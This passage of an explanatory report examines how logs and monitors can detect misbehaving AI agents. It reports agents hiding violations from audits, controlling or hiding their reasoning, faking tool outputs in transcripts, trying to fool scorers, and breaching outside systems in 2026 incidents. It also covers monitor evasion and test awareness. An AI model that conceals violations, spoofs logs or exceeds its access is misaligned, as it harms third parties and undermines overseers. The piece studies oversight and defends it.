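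| A refund in the bank's ledger but not in the log | The agent paid by a route that the log doesn't cover, the log lost the entry, or an employee paid from the same account |
| A refund in the log but not in the bank's ledger | The payment failed, the bank has not booked it yet, or the entry is false |
| A refusal in the log | The bank has nothing to compare it with |

An auditor who finds a mismatch still has to investigate its cause. In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, and the agent's sealed log shows three. Either the agent or a person using its account may have sent the fourth, and the auditor can't tell which without another record that identifies the sender. Having the gateway record which program sent each email would fix this. Zhao also warns against treating a lost record as proof of a violation, because something missing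 from the records may still have happened.

The last row of the table is a problem for the refund agent, whose mistakes are refusals. The bank's ledger would expose a refund that is missing from the log, but not a missing refusal, because no money moves when the agent refuses a claim. The auditor needs a separate record of the customers who asked. The company's web server or network provider may log every incoming connection, and if the network log shows 100,010 customer sessions on a day for which the agent's log has 100,000, ten are missing. She still doesn't know what the agent told those customers, but the company could send every customer a receipt with the decision and its hash. A customer with a receipt for an entry that isn't in the log would have good evidence against the company. This depends on customers keeping their receipts, and they probably won't look closely at a 64-character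 hash after being refused €85.

In practice, coverage is partial. In October 2026, reviewers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, estimated that OpenAI's monitoring could cover only about 75 to 94 per cent of the activity of the company's in-house agents built on GPT-5.5 or stronger models, according to the broadcaster CNA. The estimate is for monitoring, so the logs may have covered more.

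### Audits of an agent that can hide what it does

The log errors discussed so far come from faults or from people with something to lose. METR argued in October 2026 that companies should protect their logging and monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems have started to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. If an agent adapts to being checked, more checking may not produce better information.

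*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026), a working paper by two economists, models this problem mathematically. The provider announces the probability of an audit and the penalty for a proven violation, and the agent understands these odds correctly. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the violation. Hiding reduces the agent's payoff but makes an audit less likely to find the violation. Agents differ in how much they gain from a violation.

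An invented example shows the main result. The penalty is 100 points. An audit always finds an open violation but finds a hidden one only one time in five, and an agent loses 4 points by hiding a violation. One agent would gain 5 points by breaking the rule, and another would gain 10.

| Chance of an audit | Agent that would gain 5 | Agent that would gain 10 | Chance of catching a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
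| 4% | Violates openly | Violates openly | 4% |
| 10% | Obeys | Violates and hides it | 2% |
| 35% | Obeys | Obeys | No violations to catch |

At an audit rate of 4 per cent, an open violation loses an agent 4 points on average. Both agents gain more than that from violating, so both do it openly, since hiding isn't worth the effort. At 10 per cent, an open violation loses 10 points on average, and a hidden one loses 6 (4 for the hiding and 2 for the expected penalty). The agent that would gain 5 therefore stops, while the one that would gain 10 hides its violation. More auditing has halved the number of violations, but the number that the auditor finds has fallen by three quarters, so an auditor who looked only at her findings would overestimate the improvement. Gans and Holden add that the remaining violations can also do more harm to third parties, because the agent takes extra steps to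 hide them.

The provider can stop this without auditing a third of all sessions, because it writes the agent's training objective and can raise the penalty. A human employee's penalty is limited by what he owns and by the penalty he would accept before refusing the job. If the provider sets the penalty at 1,000 points, any audit rate above 3 per cent deters both agents. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions: evidence of the violation survives the attempt to hide it, the agent cannot find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and the provider can make the penalty as large as necessary.

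A penalty does not deter an agent that can hide all evidence of a violation. If hiding it takes 4 points of effort and the violation gains 10, the agent nets 6 at any penalty and any audit rate. The provider then has to make hiding harder or the violation less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it cannot finish a task properly. Letting the agent learn in advance which sessions will be audited is nearly as damaging. If learning this takes 2 points of effort, the agent gains by obeying in those sessions and violating in the rest, unless the provider audits at least 80 per cent of sessions. A log that the agent cannot reach helps prevent it from hiding evidence but does not stop it from learning which sessions will be audited.

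This result is theoretical and does not measure how often agents hide things. The paper has not been peer reviewed. Gans and Holden apply their model to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but explaining one known case afterwards is a weak test. They also model an agent as weighing gains against penalties, though they note that a penalty written into the objective need not change which action the agent prefers.

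It also has little bearing on the shoe example, because an agent that counts from the wrong date isn't hiding anything, and no penalty for being caught would lead it to the right one. If the company re-examines a random 1 per cent of its 100,000 daily sessions, it should find one of the ten daily wrong refusals about every ten days.

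## Can a record of behaviour reveal misalignment?

Even in a complete and unaltered log of 4 April, the wrong refusals are hard to find, because they end only ten of the 100,000 sessions and look like any other refusal. The company can search for them with fixed rules, have an AI model read the transcripts, compare version 4.2 with the previous version, or summarise the agent's behaviour across many conversations. How well each method works depends largely on how rare the misbehaviour is.

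### Rules, monitors and rare events

The company could turn its search for refusals made fewer than 30 days after delivery into a fixed rule, which a program applies to each new entry. Internal auditors already check business transactions in this way, and Foalem and colleagues describe this "continuous auditing" as a move from periodic to constant checks. The rule takes almost no computing and would have flagged the refusal to refund the shoes within seconds, but only if somebody had thought of it before 4 April. It also flags correct refusals, such as those for shoes that the customer has already worn. The company would need more rules to catch other mistakes, and it probably couldn't write rules for its whole refund policy, because then it wouldn't need an agent to apply the policy.

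An AI monitor can read the claim, the order and the policy together and judge whether the refusal was right. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of wrong refusals and 1 per cent of other sessions. On an average day, with ten wrong refusals in 100,000 sessions, it would flag nine of the wrong refusals and about 1,000 other sessions. A reviewer who opens a flagged session at random would therefore have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a wrong refusal.

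Statisticians call this the base-rate problem: when an event is rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. A monitor that caught all ten wrong refusals would add only one true alarm a day. To make half of the alarms true, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.009 per cent, or one session in 11,000. The 90 per cent detection rate is also an average over many kinds of mistake. If the monitor runs on the same model as the agent, it may misread the policy in the same way and miss all ten.

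Reading sessions at random takes much longer than reading flagged ones. The company would have to read about 30,000 random sessions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal, since the chance of seeing none is 0.9999^30,000, or about 5 per cent. At ten seconds per event and 20 events per session, that is 1,667 hours, roughly a year's work for one person, who would also have to recognise the mistake. Reading 335 flagged sessions gives the same chance and takes about 19 hours.

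The company can do better still by counting each version's flags before anybody reads them, but this method is slow to reveal a change. The monitor flags about 1,000 sessions a day under the old version and 1,009 under the new one, but chance alone moves the daily count by about 30 in either direction. Even if the company knew the old rate exactly, it would need about 50 days of data to distinguish the increase from chance.

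Counting flags separately for each type of order can reveal the change on the first day. Suppose all ten wrong refusals fall among the 500 daily sessions about orders that took a week or longer to arrive. Under the old version, the monitor flags about 5 of those sessions, all of them false alarms. Under the new version, it flags about 14, of which 9 are correct. If the new version behaved like the old one, 14 or more flags would occur on fewer than one day in a thousand.

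| What people read from one day's log | Sessions | Wrong refusals among them | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions chosen at random | 1,009 | 0.1 on average | 56 hours |
| All flagged sessions | 1,009 | 9 | 56 hours |
| Flagged sessions about slow deliveries | 14 | 9 | 47 minutes |

Nobody knew on 4 April that slow deliveries mattered. A program can try hundreds of groupings, but the more it tries, the more often chance will produce an alarming count. Among 1,000 groups of this size, about one would reach 14 flags on a typical day even if nothing were wrong, so the company should wait for a second day's data before it blames the new version. The program can group only by facts in the log, which is another reason to give the delivery date its own field.

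Real monitors can raise far fewer alerts than the invented one. According to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff. That is less than one such alert per 10,000 sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI adds that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is some evidence that the monitor misses little, but it could also miss the subtle failures that employees don't notice and so don't report.

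### Giving two versions the same cases

Comparing flags before and after a release isolates the effect of the release only if nothing else changed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations across several OpenAI releases. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and its successor, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its system prompts and other settings during this period, which may explain some of the variation. The refund company would have the same problem if it switched versions in the week after a big sale.

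The remedy is to give both versions the same cases. Williams and colleagues take real conversations from an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders then count the misbehaviour in the new replies. Before releasing version 4.2, the refund company could run it on one day's sessions from March, using the stored order records, and look for claims that the old version paid and the new one refuses. If the two versions' decisions differed in 200 sessions, reviewers could read them all in 11 hours, find the ten wrong refusals, and stop the release before any customer lost money.

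The results are encouraging but uneven. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of forbidden content later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual sets of deliberately difficult prompts did so 7 times. But for GPT-5.4 the replay was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, because many rates had hardly changed. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the live product, which engineers can fix.

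Graders must also be very accurate to measure such low rates. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of replies would add 1,000 false cases per 100,000, enough to hide a change from 1.7 to 35.2.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots, because a new version may call a tool in a way that the old one never did, and the log then holds no result for that call. OpenAI has another AI model invent plausible results, using a copy of the original files. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model's release in September, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to earlier models. A monitor gave 34 of Astra's replies a severity of 3 or more on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without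 asking. Astra did worse than Sol in at least one respect, as it received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Outsiders can attempt the same kind of forecast with public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Forecasts from it were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent private data. On its alignment blog, OpenAI warns that people who volunteer their chats may leave out the sensitive ones.

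### Summaries of values

Rules and monitors check for faults that somebody has described in advance. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of its Claude models, instead looked for what their conversations had in common. It defines a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence an answer, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy". The study infers these values from the replies and makes no claim about what goes on inside the model.

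The researchers started with a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. An AI model removed the mainly factual ones, which left 308,210. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values in each conversation, and software sorted the resulting 3,307 values into a hierarchy with five main categories. Human reviewers judged the lists accurate 98.8 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested which values appeared with which tasks more often than chance would explain. They set a much stricter threshold than statisticians use for a single comparison, because with so many comparisons some would pass the usual threshold by chance.

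Most of the findings were unsurprising. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations and "professionalism" in 22.9 per cent. "Healthy boundaries" came up when people asked for relationship advice. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of conversations, typically when the user wanted harmful or unethical content. But a few conversations carried labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", most of which appeared in about 0.01 per cent of conversations, or some 30 each. These conversations clustered in particular tasks, and the researchers passed them to Anthropic's safety teams as possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

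That rate is the same as the rate of wrong refusals, and the researchers found these cases without having a rule for them. They could do this because the labels were strange. A wrong refusal would probably get the same label as a right one, something like "consistency". The filter might even drop it, since a claim about dates depends mainly on facts. For the refund company, the method is better suited to showing a change in the system's manner, for example if version 4.2 expressed suspicion of customers more often than version 4.1.

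To protect privacy, the method also discards anything found in only one or a few conversations, so a single appalling conversation leaves no trace in the results. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude was judging Claude, and that a model trained to be helpful may tend to see helpfulness. More basically, labels drawn from a model's words cannot expose a model whose words are misleading, and a model that lied well would score well on honesty.

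### Is the written reasoning good evidence of motive?

Version 4.2 might refuse to refund the shoes because it miscounts the days, or because its training somehow rewarded it for paying out less money. The log entry would be the same either way. The chain of thought might show the difference, if the log keeps it. The Astra system card argues that monitors can recognise many highly destructive actions without the chain of thought, but need it to catch subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing a poor job, because the actions alone look like an honest mistake.

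The chain of thought is useful only if the model does not shape it for the reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task paired an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. The models complied in 0.1 to 15.4 per cent of cases. Often a model noted in its reasoning that it was breaking the instruction, then continued to do so. In the conference version, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5 per cent of the time with instructions like solving a genetics problem without the word "chromosome".

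Models' control over their reasoning weakened further when they reasoned for longer. In one open model, it fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models they were being monitored improved it only slightly. OpenAI concluded that models probably couldn't disguise their reasoning well enough to defeat a monitor. But the test was a proxy, since avoiding a word on request differs from hiding a motive. The researchers also said they didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low.

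Models' ability to control their reasoning text rose sharply within six months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the new model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, better at controlling its reasoning text, and less likely to put incriminating information in it. According to the system card, in chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the instruction about its reasoning 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. In one example, researchers asked each model a quiz question and told it to think about anything else. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and it then gave the right answer.

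That example is worse for a log reader than an empty field, because the log would contain a fluent chain of thought with no visible connection to the decision. OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. Its control over the reasoning text increased during training, whereas in March more training had reduced control. OpenAI has not found the cause, but it is quite confident that the model's architecture is not responsible, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training.

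Some outside experts still worry about Astra's architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers several times. The experts fear that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all, though they do not necessarily think it has made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard.

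Much of the evidence about Astra comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, and the refund agent has no such instruction. But Astra's reasoning was also less informative under ordinary conditions. It was shorter and more often nearly empty. Where Astra wrote longer chains of thought, most of the gap closed, though some remained. In one set of health questions, a controlled change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning did not reveal this influence and gave a separate, plausible rationale instead. The refund agent's "33 days since purchase" could be a rationale of this kind. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it really needs inside unrelated text, which suggests that hard tasks are still easier to monitor than simple ones such as counting days.

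An incriminating chain of thought is therefore better evidence than an innocent one. If the agent writes in its reasoning that the customer is within the 30 days and that refusing saves money, the company has good reason to suspect more than a counting error. If the reasoning contains only a miscount, a miscount is the most likely explanation, but the company should test it. It can replay the claim for the shoes with the order date moved from 2 March to 8 March and the delivery date left at 9 March, so that the customer wrote 27 days after ordering. If, over a hundred runs, version 4.2 nearly always refuses the original claim and nearly always pays the altered one, the order date is driving the decision, whatever reason the agent gives.

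The same doubt applies to OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. The monitor judged misalignment by reading each model's chain of thought, and Astra's contains less evidence. Serious flags fell from 73 to 34, but some of that fall may be because Astra writes less down. Astra probably did improve, since it also did better in tests that checked its actions, but how much is uncertain.

The refund company may not get access to the raw chain of thought, because suppliers generally keep it private. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave assessors the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but that was a voluntary pilot. Missing reasoning may matter less than expected for some purposes. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat experiment, the average error for misaligned behaviour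 rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What deployment records show that tests miss

Before the release, the company presumably tested version 4.2 on invented claims. Its testers may not have thought of slow deliveries, but an agent can also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read transcripts and decide whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the standard tests, and mistook 5.38 per cent of real conversations for tests. It relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misjudged came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments.

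This measures what a model can work out when asked, which is more than it may consider while doing a task. But models can also show awareness of being tested without being asked. In tests for scheming (covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend), GPT-5.2 mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations. OpenAI accepts that such awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

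Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had the same difficulty with Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, the model expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6 per cent of samples. Apollo had only three days to test the model, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment.

A log of real use largely avoids this problem. Real customers' complaints rarely contain clues such as the name "Test Customer" or order number 00001, so they give the agent little reason to suspect a test. Replays of real conversations keep most of this advantage. GPT-5.2 judged 5.12 per cent of the replays to be tests, nearly the same share as for the real conversations. The advantage may be shrinking, however. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared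 with 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol.

Tests are still necessary when deployment records exist, because the records seldom contain the rarest failures. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has less than a 10 per cent chance of including it. Testers can create the rare situation on purpose if they have thought of it.

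### What no log shows

A log records what an agent did in the circumstances that arose. Suppose version 4.2 handles 100,000 sessions in a day without a wrong refusal. By the arithmetic that gave 30,000 sessions earlier, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of wrong refusals is below 3 in 100,000, which still allows up to three a day. This estimate applies only to customers, products and instructions like those already in the log. If no customer has yet asked to return a €5,000 watch, the log doesn't show how the agent would handle that request.

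Small changes in an agent's instructions can greatly change its behaviour. The Astra system card reports simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra carried out simulated attacks on outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. The institute cautions that Astra often considered whether the exercise was a simulation, so it might behave differently in real use. But a company whose instructions always contained the explicit ban would collect an almost clean log, and would learn little from it about how the agent would behave if someone removed the ban. The log would be equally clean if an agent behaved well only because it expected people to read it.

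Some harm never appears in the log. A customer who has heard that the shop refuses everyone may not bother to claim, so there is no session for a monitor to read. Another is refused and, without the €85, pays the electricity bill late, which the log doesn't record. Huang and colleagues open their paper with a student who asks an AI assistant for career advice. The transcript of such a conversation would contain the advice, but not whether the student took it or regretted it ten years later. To learn about these harms, the company has to look at complaints, disputed card payments and surveys of people who stopped buying from it.

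## What did the logs show in the incidents of 2025 and 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July. Over the following months, other companies reported that their own agents had misbehaved, in some cases months earlier. Most of these agents were being tested, often with safeguards switched off, unlike the deployed refund agent. But their developers had kept full transcripts, often including the chain of thought, which is more than the refund company is likely to have. If those records did not lead to quick detection, a less detailed log probably wouldn't either.

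The delay in the table runs from the first known event until somebody told the affected party or, if that date is unknown, the public. For cases dated only by month, the table gives the shortest or longest possible delay.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer or tester knew | Who was told, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent of the security firm Xbow breaks into a system during a lab test | About December 2025 | By 22 July 2026 | Public, 22 July | About 7 months |
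| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 24 July | The organisations, 27 July; public, 30 July | At least 88 days |
| A Google model is involved in a similar incident | May | By September | Public, September | At least 93 days |
| Unidentified agents try to hack Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Unknown | Canadian government, 28 September | 123 days |
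| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; public, 21 July | 9 days |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 9 October | Public, 9 October | 83 days |
| Agents in British government tests act against outside projects and people | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | Public, 4 August | 10 days |
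| Agents in a test involving the firm Trajectory Labs probe the website of Epoch AI, a research group | October | By November | Public, November | At most 60 days |

### What OpenAI recorded and what it noticed

OpenAI's technical report on the attack, published on 26 August, includes a minute-by-minute timeline that starts at 07:59 UTC on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file to Artifactory, an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another, but they used this service to leave each other messages. The company later reconstructed nearly three months of this activity, so it already had the records while the activity was happening.

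Its staff also saw parts of the activity as it happened. Around 26 May, a team noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the service failed, responders found signs that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and replaced it with a rebuilt copy, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. The incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

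Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. It failed to act on 27 June, when an alert went off and responders found the cause, but somebody decided to carry on. OpenAI's report does not give the reason for that decision. An audit trail like the one Ojewale and colleagues propose would contain it.

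Hugging Face reacted faster than OpenAI. It cut off the intruders on 13 July, two days after they got in, and announced the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. Callahan reports in the trade publication Forkast that an AI-assisted system had flagged suspicious activity in Hugging Face's data processing. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

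An alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure led to the answer. While following it up, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Attribution therefore depended on comparing two organisations' records, much as Zhao recommends. Without the attack on its own infrastructure, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection.

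OpenAI says its current monitor, which reads the chain of thought, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its earlier monitoring had focused on in-house coding agents rather than research tests. The claim about the current monitor is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for, and does not say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the response had been different from the one on 27 June. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

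### What METR could check

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at its offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), appeared on the same day as OpenAI's. They worked from a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million relevant entries they reduced to more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts with the raw chain of thought. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

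METR checked the transcripts for completeness by comparing them with the board. It took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. It estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90 per cent of what agents had done there. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' software environments had been reset. The transcripts also did not record the time of each action, which is the first field in the refund log. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

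The choice of transcripts affected the findings. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR asked for more, and for the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The investigators learned only on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a joint project, was the name of an agent.

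Some of the records were also false. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had faked. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST" because the computer had run a different command. METR found only small, obvious trials like this one, and warned that more sophisticated fakes would have been harder to detect. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked calls, unless OpenAI means that the transcripts correctly show what the agent requested and what came back, even though they are wrong about what the computer did. A hash chain would not have exposed these fakes, because the entries were already false when they were recorded.

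METR was less worried about the message board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the system that held it, so an agent could have deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thinks this is unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages earlier but never saw them succeed.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. METR gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. Sol was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code, with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol did not make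 clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When METR asked another Sol agent to review the case, it suggested that the first account had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

METR did not catch Sol lying, but is not confident it would have noticed a lie. It also says nobody could have done the investigation in the time available without AI help. A model from another company might have shared some of Sol's faults, but it would not have been judging its own conduct.

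OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate only events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR says the formal scope started on 26 June, but almost all its data came from the shorter period. The parties agreed on seven questions, which left out the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of OpenAI's response. So METR did not examine why the staff on call let the test continue.

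The investigators could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had withdrawn it, and they had to ask OpenAI for each set of data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in METR's private version. METR says it disclosed in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of its decisions about the text.

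The two reports give different motives for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to steal solutions to their tasks. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. METR's explanation fits the records better, because the agents had worked out within hours of setting up the board how to generate the expected answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

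### Breaches that nobody noticed for months

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Six of these runs contained breaches of three real organisations' systems. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April.

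The transcripts contained the evidence from the start. One incident accounted for four of the six runs, and in each of them the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued. In another incident, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published the package. Fifteen real computers ran it. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches, and as of 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

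Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. It does not give the sample size, but a random 10 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have missed all six that mattered about 53 per cent of the time, and a random 1 per cent would have missed them 94 per cent of the time. Reviewing more transcripts would not have been enough on its own, because Anthropic also found that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

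Irregular, an Israeli security company, was involved in the tests that led to these breaches. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and said the problem "was solved during the same day where everything happened". That can only be true of the repair, because Anthropic dates the first breach to April and the discovery to July.

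Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying fault that one of its customers, evidently Anthropic, made public on 30 July. If so, Google's disclosure, reportedly made in September about events in May, adds little to what is known about what can go wrong, but it does add to the evidence about delay, because it came at least a month after Anthropic's. Irregular waited to publish its findings until all the customers concerned had commented, so it let them decide when the public would hear about a fault it already knew of.

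The Australian case had two delays. AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* lists it as a case of an OpenAI agent reportedly gaining unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal during a research task. By the reported dates, OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of the access, then another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. A better monitor could shorten the first delay. The second came after OpenAI knew of the access, and the dates alone do not show whether the company was still checking the facts or was slow to report them.

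Outsiders sometimes find traces that the developer has not reported, but those traces may not identify the agent. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) describes how Transluce, a research lab, found failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada. The attempts resembled activity that Transluce had recently attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the lab could not confidently link them to the company. The Canadian government said there was no sign of a breach, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings. The Philadelphia police website received the model's false tip about an unsolved murder and marked it as spam, so nobody there had a reason to investigate the sender.

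The two newest reports, reportedly from November, cover the same events from both sides. Trajectory Labs reported on the test, and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* described three occasions when agents probed its site and impersonated staff. Epoch AI says the agents accessed no private data. Readers can compare the two accounts, as OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their credentials.

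*AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reports that Xbow revealed the oldest case the day after OpenAI's disclosure. About seven months earlier, Xbow had forgotten to switch on its safeguards during a test, and its agent had stolen credentials and used them to explore the target's Slack workspace. The article also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught every model it tested trying to cheat at least some of the time, and that models often did not admit it when questioned afterwards. Asking an agent what it did is therefore a poor substitute for keeping a record.

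### METR's 44 incidents

Before any of these cases became public, METR had collected a larger set for its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR assessed whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that in February and March 2026 they plausibly could have started a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention.

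The cases came from three sources. METR took 18 from its own tests, choosing those that looked most interesting in a quick review of more than 100 cases of successful cheating. An AI agent searched public documents and found another 24, 21 in Anthropic's system cards and three in an OpenAI blog post. Participating companies shared the last two anonymously. Nearly half of the cases come from one company's publications, and none of the public cases comes from Google or Meta. This probably reflects what companies publish more than how their agents behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

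METR graded each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the cases within each level, although seven of the cases came from that model's own system card. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

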